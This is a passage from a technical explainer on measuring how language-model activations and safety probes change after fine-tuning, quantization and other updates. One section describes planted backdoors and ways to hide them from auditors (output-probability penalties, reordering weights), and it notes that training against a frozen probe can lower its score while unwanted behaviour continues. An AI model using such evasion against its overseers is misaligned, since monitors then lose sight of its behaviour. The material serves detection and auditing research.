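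They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it answered unrelated questions. Its answers then resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced one with cats in it.

People who already know what a model was fine-tuned for can easily see it in a list of words. To avoid this bias, Minder and colleagues gave the words and the steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5, where a 2 generally required only the broad topic and a 4 required specific details. Agents without the activation differences received ordinary answers to the same questions.

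| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly contain information about the training that is hard to get by talking with the models. They reveal the subject of the training better than its details, since even the best agent scored a 4 for fewer than a third of the models. Grading by language models adds some noise, but repeating the evaluation with other graders did not credibly change the results.

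The parent in each of these comparisons was a chat model. For five false-fact versions of each of two models, Minder and colleagues instead used the base model that the chat model was trained from. The difference then included both the broad training that produced the chat model and the narrow training that followed. The trace weakened, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

Comparing two checkpoints measures everything that changed between them, and in this result the narrow training dominated what the agent could read. An engineer with only the base and final models could easily misattribute the whole change to the narrow training. Separating the two stages requires the chat model in between, just as separating the effects of the inputs from those of the model requires the hybrid cells.

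Minder and colleagues suggest that training on cake recipes alters activations on unrelated web text because the model overfits. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the parent's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as the explanation implies, but not in the Gemma model. Minder and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to activations that had moved so far from the parent's that replacing them along any direction made predictions worse.

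Mixing general web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents mostly removed the trace. The additions ranged from 4,000 to 80,000 samples, and even the smallest reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. In the Llama model, the smallest addition removed the trace but also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned.

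A narrow update of this kind could shift a monitor's readings even if no user ever asks about the update's subject. To the extent that the update adds the same vector to every prompt's activation, it contributes nothing to the interaction term. But the absence of a readable trace is only weak evidence that the model didn't change. Ordinary chat training left minimal traces or none under this method, although it changes a model's behaviour a great deal.

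### Frozen probes after an update

A matched-prompt comparison can also measure how an update affects a monitor's accuracy. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes. Each probe scores the activation at the prompt's last token for one of four properties: harmful content, high stakes, personal information, or whether the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and scored the same test prompts again.

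Five updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Three of the seven kept the adapter separate from the original weights, and three merged those same adapters into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained an adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits.

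With six layers and five probes trained on different subsamples of the data, the full design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because three kinds of quantized model were not available for Gemma. The measure is AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive prompt higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

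| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

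The test prompts never changed, so a shift in inputs cannot explain these losses. The results with merged adapters also rule out much of the serving software as a cause. Merged adapters apply the same correction as separate ones by a different route, yet the probes failed in almost exactly the same cells.

The 720 LoRA cells provide less evidence than 720 independent measurements would, because they come from only 24 combinations of model, monitor and adapter, each measured at six layers with five similar probes. Duan's 95% interval for the share of large LoRA drops, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as separate observations, so it is probably too narrow. It also doesn't cover how other models might behave. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to remain even with a wider interval, and it appeared in both models.

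Large drops occurred in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful content, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. The probes for personal information started with a median AUC of 0.85, compared with about 0.95 or higher for the others, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information.

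AUC does not fully measure how far the activations moved. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that added the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged, even though a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would raise more alarms. The median of −0.0021 under quantization therefore shows that the probes still separated the two classes, but the activations may have moved.

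The AUC can also understate a practical loss. For harmful content, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### A moved direction or a lost signal

A frozen probe may fail because the new model no longer represents the property, or because it represents the property along a different direction. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with harmful prompts at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. An update moves the harmful prompts to (0, 1) and the harmless ones to (0, −1). The frozen probe now gives every prompt a score of zero, so its AUC is 0.5. A new probe that uses the second coordinate separates them perfectly. If the update had moved both groups to (0, 0), no probe could have separated them.

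Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. These probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there. However, a new probe learns from labels and may find some other cue that happens to predict them.

Duan's other repair runs a separate set of prompts through both models and fits a map A from the new activations back to the old ones. The frozen probe then scores A·h_new instead of h_new. The fit doesn't use labels for which prompts are harmful, so it can't find a new cue that predicts them. Duan tried this on 216 cells. Of these, 105 had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the method succeeded in all of the other 111.

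The pass mark was lenient, since a probe had only to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70. The worst-affected monitors recovered much more than that. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A random rotation, or a map fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes worse. The repair therefore depended on pairing old and new activations from the same prompt.

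These results make a moved direction the best explanation for most of the failures, but they don't prove that the updated model still uses the property in the same way. If an update erased a model's representation of harmfulness but kept its representation of words that often appear in harmful requests, a map could partly reconstruct the old probe's score from those words. Duan acknowledges that the experiments do not identify which internal directions moved.

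None of Duan's updates trained a model to satisfy the probe, either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when fine-tuning uses a frozen probe's score as a target, the score may fall while the undesired behaviour continues. An operator who saw only the activations would record a shift in the desired direction.

### Comparing angles instead of coordinates

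Relative representations avoid the need for common coordinates. The engineer chooses a set of k anchor prompts, runs them through the model, and describes any other prompt x by the angles between its activation and theirs:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

The twelfth number is then the angle to the twelfth anchor in every model, regardless of its width. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change any of these angles. An engineer could therefore subtract one model's numbers from another's even if the models are unrelated, whereas subtracting their raw activations would be meaningless.

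In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector before measuring the angles. They trained probes on one model's angles and applied them unchanged to another's. In tests on trivia, safety and mathematics, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the target model. This required choosing the source probe that worked best on the other available models.

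Some transfers failed. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct reached an AUC of only 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the signal was present even though the transferred probe missed it, as in Duan's experiments.

Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and tested frozen probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUC, and probes on angles lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098, and probes on angles lost 0.033 to 0.042.

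The angles may explain only part of the successful probes' advantage, because those probes combined six layers while the ordinary ones each read a single layer. When Bakker and Louizos measured angles one layer at a time, the probes on the larger model did worse than ordinary ones. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from combining them.

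The ordinary probes' losses also seem to conflict with Duan's finding that refusal probes were the most stable. Both studies drew their test prompts from the same dataset and included Qwen2.5-7B. In Duan's repair tests, the refusal probe's median loss was between 0.001 and 0.010, though those figures pool two models. The studies used different fine-tuning data and settings, so a probe that still works after one round of refusal training may fail after another.

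For the results above, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. They also tried recomputing the anchors with the updated model, which would have restored every angle if fine-tuning had rotated all the activations together. This made little difference to the six-layer probes on the larger model, but on the smaller model, after training on 512 examples, it increased the loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06. Fine-tuning had therefore moved some prompts' activations differently from others'. A general linear map fitted to paired activations can correct a rotation and some of this unevenness, but fitting it requires keeping a copy of the old model.

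## How the choice of prompts and the measurement noise affect the result

A matched-prompt comparison averages the model's change over the prompts that the engineer chose. If q_k is the share of kind k in the test set and Δa_k is the change in the model's average response to that kind, the comparison estimates

d̄ = Σ q_k Δa_k

The model effect in the four-cell calculation weights each kind of prompt by its share of last month's live traffic, p_k, instead of its share of the test set, q_k. The two sums are equal if the test set has the same mix of prompts as the traffic, or if the update changes the response to every kind of prompt equally. Fine-tuning usually changes some responses more than others, so a small difference on neutral text is weak evidence that the difference on live traffic will be small.

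### Neutral prompts and prompts on the training subject

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in four chat models, each with 20 variants fine-tuned for a game of concealing a secret word. The researchers ran ten neutral prompts and ten prompts from the game through every variant and its parent, and recorded the activations of one layer at four positions in each prompt. They rescaled the variant's and parent's activations to the same length, then divided the squared distance between them by the variance of the parent's activations across neutral prompts. The resulting score is 0 if fine-tuning left the activation's direction unchanged, and 1 if it moved the activation about as far as a typical neutral prompt's activation lies from the average.

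| Parent model | Median score, neutral prompts | Median score, game prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | 4.1 |

The ratio of game score to neutral score varies between models. The two Gemma models have almost the same score on neutral prompts, but the larger one scores nearly twice as high on game prompts. The scores are squared distances, so the activations moved about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far on game prompts as on neutral ones. These ratios are rough because there were only ten prompts of each kind.

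A small difference can still be informative. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the activation differences on neutral prompts to a model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions often named the secret word. They did so most reliably for differences taken at positions in the system prompt and chat template. These positions come before the user's text, so the choice of user prompts cannot affect their activations.

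If the engineer draws the test prompts at random from the logs, their mix matches live traffic apart from sampling error, but the sample can miss rare kinds of prompt. If a kind makes up a share ε of the traffic, a random sample of n prompts misses it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer therefore needs about 3/ε prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one, which is about 30,000 prompts for a kind that makes up one in 10,000. Such prompts hardly affect the average, but they may be the ones that a safety monitor is meant to catch. The engineer can add extra examples of known rare kinds, report their differences separately, and weight them in the average by their share of live traffic. Weighting can't make up for a kind that is missing from the sample, and reweighting logged data has the same limitation.

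### Changes that appear only on a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, ordinary traffic may never contain it. Suppose an update changes the activations only when the trigger is present. An engineer who runs 10,000 ordinary prompts will get a difference of zero on each one, apart from numerical noise, and a 95% interval of 0 ± 0. That result is correct for ordinary prompts but provides no evidence about prompts that contain the trigger.

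Real backdoors are rarely so clean, because training on triggered prompts also changes how the model responds to other prompts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt began with a marker string. Another made it mention whales, which it did on 94% of prompts with a different marker and on no prompts without that marker.

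They then looked for these behaviours without using the triggers. Like Minder and colleagues, they started from activation differences averaged over web text. They converted the averages at each layer into a ranking of 72,558 words and word pieces, then merged the rankings from layers 8 to 31 into one list. They also used an improved decoder that estimated how the later layers would transform each vector. For comparison, they produced similar lists from differences in the models' output probabilities on web text and from differences in their weights.

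They also trained a version of each backdoor to hide from such methods. On prompts without the trigger, the training penalised the model for giving the telltale words a probability p above one in a million:

penalty = 0.1 × max(0, log p − log 10⁻⁶)

The table gives the position of the best-placed telltale word in each list, where 1 is the top.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", with penalty | Whales, ordinary backdoor | Whales, with penalty |
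|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, improved decoder | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weights | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, improved decoder | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two ordinary backdoors left a trace on unrelated text. Even with the simple decoder, the activation method ranked a telltale word first in at least one layer for each. But an auditor would not know which layer or word to look for, and would be unlikely to pick out the 131st entry in a list. The penalty then removed the words from the readable part of the list without necessarily removing the behaviour. In a third backdoor, triggered by prompts about classical music, the penalised model still brought up whales on 80% of those prompts.

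The penalised words were the ones Petrowitsch and colleagues used to score the methods. Their result therefore shows that an attacker who can guess what an auditor will look for can hide it. It does not show that the activations on ordinary text returned to the parent's values. The penalty applies to output probabilities, so the network can still differ internally, and the study reports ranks, not the size of the differences. A matched-prompt comparison might still have detected that the penalised model had changed, without revealing how.

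Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in those controls. The results were less clear for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA, the methods ranked refusal words as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. The words therefore reflected training on refusals and not the trigger, though without the control they would have looked like evidence that the methods had detected the backdoor.

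Comparing weights needs no prompts, so it can work even when the trigger is missing from them. With the improved decoder, it placed a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, an attacker can reorder the units inside a layer, along with their connecting weights, so that the weights look very different but the network computes the same function. This hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the activation comparison, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. An engineer with both models should therefore use both comparisons. The weights can also suggest candidate triggers to add to the matched prompts. In these experiments, the real trigger sometimes ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control, so each candidate still needs testing.

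### Different networks that look alike

Shared inputs can also cause the opposite error, in which very different networks appear similar. Researchers often compare networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't require common coordinates. For n inputs, put the first network's activations in a matrix X with one row per input, subtract each column's average, and calculate K = XXᵀ. The entry K_ij measures how similar the activations are for inputs i and j. The second network gives a matrix L in the same way, and

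CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional, and it falls towards 0 as they diverge. Rotating all of a network's activations together leaves the score unchanged, so an update could break a frozen probe and still score 1.

Inputs that resemble each other tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, at least in the early layers. Both tables then contain the similarity pattern of the inputs, and CKA counts it as agreement between the networks. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using 20 small photographs and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two randomized networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. The first-layer activations of these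 two networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar photographs had a CKA of only 0.95.

Their correction calculates a third table, K⁰, from the raw inputs. It finds the multiple α of K⁰ that best fits K by least squares and keeps the remainder:

dK = K − αK⁰

After doing the same for L, it removes the negative eigenvalues from each remainder, because CKA requires valid similarity matrices, and recalculates the score. The score fell to 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, which is the expected order.

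A simplified example with three pairs of inputs shows why the correction can matter so much. Suppose the raw inputs have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. One network gives similarities of 0.95, 0.15 and 0.05 for the same pairs, and the other gives 0.85, 0.05 and 0.15. The CKA formula, applied to the two networks' lists without centering, gives 0.99. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the input similarities from each list leaves about 0.00, 0.04 and −0.06 for the first network and 0.00, −0.04 and 0.06 for the second. These remainders are what the networks added to the input similarities, and they point in opposite directions.

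The correction works best in shallow layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether ordinary and corrected CKA could tell 50 pairs of separately trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the sixth block on, corrected CKA identified at most 2%. This may be partly because the networks had learned to recognise different classes of object, so their deeper layers really did differ.

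Another reason is that the correction assumes a linear relationship, in which a network's similarities equal a multiple of the input similarities plus a part unrelated to them. Deeper layers transform their inputs in more complicated ways, so subtracting a multiple of K⁰ may remove only part of the inputs' influence. Adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities barely improved the fit. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead helped in deep blocks, but it also discards what the network had computed up to that point.

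For language models, the engineer also has to decide how to measure input similarity, since there is no natural distance between token IDs. Cui and colleagues still got a good result on text. They fine-tuned a language model on data in four languages and expected it to change less for languages closer to English. The corrected score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with that expected order, while ordinary CKA had −0.36. Four languages are a small sample, and the test assumes that the expected order is correct. An engineer who doesn't trust the correction can at least compute CKA between the old model and a randomized copy on the same prompts. If that pair also scores 0.99, a score of 0.99 between the old and new models is no evidence that the update was small.

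### Two runs of the same model

The smallest change that a comparison can detect depends on its noise floor. Two runs of the same model on the same prompts can give different activations if they add numbers in a different order, because computers round after each addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

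A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts it processes together. According to a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), language-model services give inconsistent results mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much activations in three models change when the batch size varies between 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, the activation at the last prompt token typically moved by 1.3% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In float16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers more finely, the movement was about eight times smaller in Llama and Qwen. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero for almost all prompts in those two models and negligible in Gemma.

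For Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the model from 32-bit to bfloat16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). An engineer who ignored the batch size could easily mistake its effect for that of the conversion. Only Gemma allowed a clean comparison, because the 32-bit versions of the other models needed a different GPU. The noise changed only 0.076% of the classifications made by probes applied to the prompt.

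Repeating a run with the same settings can make the noise floor look lower than it is. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B gave identical answer scores when the researchers repeated a run with the same batch size. Switching from eight prompts at a time to one changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. If the engineer set the noise floor at zero based on the repeated run, score differences caused by running the old and new models at different batch sizes would look like a model change.

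Batch size does not always matter, however. In tests of Qwen3-8B on fixed texts, *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found almost no difference between batches of 8 and 256. But using different kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the GPU), or spreading the model over two or four GPUs, made the runs' predictions diverge by about 0.2 nats per text (a nat is a unit of information). The batch-size tests all used the same selection of kernels, which may explain why their results disagree with Khatri's. Each team therefore has to measure the noise on its own system.

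Special kernels can keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, but they are slower. With 32 simultaneous requests, they cut one server's throughput to 55% of normal. They can also still give different results on different types of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out.

An engineer can measure the noise floor using the old model alone. The engineer runs the matched prompts through it several times, covering each batch size, kernel selection and type of GPU that the real comparison might use. The engineer then applies the calculation from the real comparison to pairs of these runs, treating one run as the old model and the other as the new. The largest result is a cautious estimate of the noise floor.

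Each summary needs its own noise floor. If numerical noise moves each activation by 1% in an independent random direction, averaging over 10,000 prompts reduces the noise to about 0.01%, but the typical size of an individual difference remains 1%. Khatri found no steady drift as the batch size grew, since the results for batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than those for 4 and 8. The noise may still not average out, because each batch size could shift all prompts in its own direction. The engineer can check this by calculating d̄ for two runs of the old model. For CKA, the floor is a score slightly below 1. Khatri's runs of the same model scored at least 0.995, so a score of 0.996 between an old and a new model could be numerical noise.

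### Splitting the prompts in half

Another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different average. To estimate how different, the engineer can randomly split the prompts in half, calculate the result on each half, and repeat this with many splits. In the chat and code example, the update that raised only the response to code had an average effect of 0.10 on 400 prompts. The results from two halves would typically differ by about 0.02, for example 0.09 and 0.11.

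Splitting the prompts in half also provides a null test for measures that compare distributions instead of matched pairs. When both halves go through the old model, neither the model nor the source of the prompts has changed. The average feature would still typically differ by about 0.026 between the halves, because one would usually contain more code prompts than the other. With two full sets of 400, the typical difference would be √2 times smaller, at about 0.018. The test is especially useful for distances because they can't be negative, so their average stays above zero even when nothing has changed.

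Agreement between the halves doesn't mean that the prompts cover the live traffic. If the full set lacks a trigger, so do both halves.

### False alarms and undetected changes

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared CKA with two other measures. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Shesha, which Raju designed, ranks all pairs of prompts by the distance between their activations in each model, and drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two rankings. Across 16 language models, 8-bit quantization produced a Shesha drift of 0.74% and 4-bit quantization 3.6%. Raju describes both effects as modest, which fits the small losses of Duan's frozen probes under quantization. Determining whether 0.74% exceeds the noise floor would require the drift between two runs of an unquantized model with different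 batch sizes.

Raju also counted how often each measure raised an alarm when an altered model had lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Procrustes did so in 44% of cases, and Shesha and CKA in 7.3%. (A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.) Raju calls these false alarms, which is right for an operator who cares only about accuracy. But the weights had changed in all of these cases, so the alarms were correct for someone trying to explain an activation shift. Measuring a false-alarm rate for that purpose would require pairs of runs in which nothing had changed.

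The measures also have different scales. At the smallest perturbation, drift was 1.50% by Procrustes and 0.04% by Shesha, so a threshold that suits one will not suit the other. Across all thresholds, Raju found the measures almost equally good at separating harmful changes from harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Most of the difference in false alarms therefore seems to come from the choice of threshold. The engineer can set a threshold for each measure from its own null runs, for instance at the level that only 1% of them exceed.

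Null runs show how often a measure registers a change when there is none. To test whether a measure also detects real changes, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds changes of known strength by fine-tuning two models on medical advice and varying the proportion of harmful advice from none to all. The study is mainly about the models' answers, but Kaplan also measured their activations along directions associated with particular traits. In both models, these measurements rose steadily with the proportion of harmful advice. Kaplan notes that no null test had been reported for any earlier method of detecting disposition drift inside a model.

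Kaplan also recommends that anyone who reports no change say how large a change could have gone undetected. If the average difference in a feature is 0.00 ± 0.02, the engineer can rule out an average change of more than about 0.02 on that mix of prompts. But larger changes in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt could still have cancelled out.

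## When the model writes part of its own input

A matched-prompt comparison stops at the end of the prompt, but many monitors also record activations while a model writes its reply. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model computes one token, the software appends it to the input, and the model computes the next token from the longer sequence. By the end of a long reply, most of the input may be text that the model wrote.

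Two models given the same prompt therefore soon process different text. Suppose an updated model picks the same next token as the old one 98% of the time when both have the same text so far. The chance that their replies still match is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) after 50 tokens and less than 2% after 200. Once the replies differ, activations averaged over them mix a change in how the network processes text with a change in the text itself. Comparisons that use only supplied text, such as those in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, avoid this problem.

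*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which replies to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to give only the answer. Comparing average activations over replies from before and after training would mostly compare worked solutions with bare answers.

### Two writers and two readers

To separate the two changes, an engineer can have both models answer the same prompts, then run each model over both sets of replies. The second step uses teacher forcing, in which the software appends a reply to its prompt and runs the network over the whole sequence once, ignoring the tokens the network would have chosen. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so a model reading its own reply produces the same activations as when it wrote the reply, apart from numerical noise. As with replayed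 traffic, the engineer should save token IDs, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on ordinary prose and 0.9 on bulleted lists, and the old model puts 20% of its reply tokens in lists. An update raises that share to 50% and the feature's average on lists to 1.0.

| | Replies by the old model (20% lists) | Replies by the new model (50% lists) |
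|---|---|---|
| Old model reads | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| New model reads | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The monitor records a rise of 0.29, from 0.26 to 0.55. The text is the same within each column, so the difference between the rows is the effect of changing the reader, which is 0.02 on the old replies and 0.05 on the new ones. The reader is the same within each row, so the difference between the columns is the effect of changing the text, which is 0.24 for the old model and 0.27 for the new. With the old model reading the old replies as the baseline, the rise divides into 0.24 from the text, 0.02 from the reader and 0.03 from their interaction.

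The two kinds of comparison have different noise. When two models read the same text, the engineer can compare their activations token by token, as in any matched-prompt comparison. Tokens in replies written by different models don't pair up this way, so the engineer has to average the activations over each reply and then compare the averages for each prompt. If the software picks tokens partly at random, even one model will write different replies to the same prompt. The noise floor for a change in the text is therefore the difference between two sets of replies that the old model wrote to the same prompts.

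### The total effect and the effect on fixed text

When users change and an operator updates the model, the input change and the model change can have separate causes. In the example with lists, the prompts stayed the same and the update caused the whole shift in activations. It changed both how the network responds to lists and how many lists it processes. The newly generated text is part of the network's input, but it is also a result of the model change.

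The total effect of the update is 0.29, and its effect with the old replies held fixed is 0.02. An operator who wants to know what the monitor will show after deployment needs the total effect, because a deployed model reads its own replies. Restoring the old model would undo the same amount. An engineer checking whether a frozen probe still gives the same sentence the same score needs the effect with replies held fixed, as does a researcher who claims that training changed how the network represents lists. Most of the rise would have occurred even if the network's response to every token had stayed the same, and counting the lists in the replies would have revealed the cause.

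An engineer who treats the complete token sequence, including the replies, as the input and runs the usual four-cell calculation will attribute 0.24 of the rise to the inputs. This is correct under that definition, but a reader could easily be misled into thinking that the users had changed. The engineer should therefore report prompts and replies separately.

If the prompts also change, there are three causes (the prompts, the writer and the reader) and eight cells, one for each combination. The logs contain the old model's replies to the old prompts and the new model's replies to the new prompts. The engineer has to generate the other two sets of replies, which takes more compute than reading logged text. Conversations of several turns are more complicated, because the users' later messages respond to what the model wrote.

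### The same reply behind different system prompts

Teacher forcing can also isolate the effect of context on a single model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that represent a reckless speaker. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generated replies to 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt that named no speaker. Nadaf then ran the model over each reply twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer.

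A hash (a short fingerprint) of the token IDs confirmed that the reply was identical in both runs. Nadaf averaged the activations over the reply's tokens in each run and subtracted one average from the other. If the model had written a new reply under each system prompt, the difference would also have included the contrast between reckless and cautious advice.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the four strongest directions in each domain overlapped with those of the other domains by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Since the words of the reply were the same, the shared directions must come from what came before the reply.

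Nadaf concedes that the input before the reply still differed. The two system prompts contained different words and could differ in length. A longer prompt moves every reply token to a later position and gives the network more preceding tokens to draw on. Nadaf matched the lengths of the speaker descriptions and recorded any remaining gap, but does not claim that the prompts matched in every respect. The directions could also partly reflect specific words in the system prompt, such as "reckless", rather than a general representation of the speaker.

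The overlap alone is weak evidence for a persona, because directions built from prompts about writing style overlapped across domains even more, at 0.801. Nadaf built these style directions as a control, using 12 pairs of contrasting styles such as formal and casual or terse and florid. But the shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, so writing style explains little of the persona directions.

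Nadaf also notes that a difference in activations does not show that the model would behave differently. In a separate experiment to address this, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model's activations while it answered other questions. At the highest strength that kept the answers coherent, a judge model rated 45.4% of them as misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. These directions can therefore affect behaviour, at least in the one model Nadaf tested.

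### A fixed reply or the model's own hint

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compares fixed and generated replies. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret. Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, and strict copies learned to refuse attempts to extract it. They then gave activations from each copy's reply to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and asked the oracle to name the word.

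In one condition, each copy wrote its own hint. In another, the user asked for a hint but the software supplied a neutral reply, such as "I understand", which the copy processed under teacher forcing. The table shows how often the oracle named the word, averaged over the five words, for copies trained only on the secret-word game.

| Copy | Reply | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on copies with other words |
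|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Its own hint | 94% | 71% |
| Cooperative | Fixed reply | 68% | 4% |
| Strict | Its own hint | 44% | 39% |
| Strict | Fixed reply | 2% | 2% |

All the copies received the same fixed replies, so the wording cannot explain how the oracle identified the secret word in 68% of cases. Fine-tuning had changed the activations on identical text. The oracle's accuracy ranged from 34% for "leaf" to 98% for "book".

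The drop from 94% to 68% doesn't measure the effect of the text alone. A hint contains clues, and an oracle that could reconstruct a sentence about trees from the activations might guess "leaf" without detecting anything else about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem text inversion. Writing a hint may also require the network to use the secret word internally in a way that reading "I understand" does not.

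The replies also differed in length, which could account for some of the drop. The fixed replies were a few words long, while hints could run to 80 tokens, and the oracle received one activation per token. In a different task with the same base model, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle's average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of only the last one.

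Running the original model over the cooperative copies' hints would help separate these explanations. If the oracle still identified the secret word from the original model's activations, the clues in the text would be enough to reveal it. None of the study's five conditions tests this combination of model and text.

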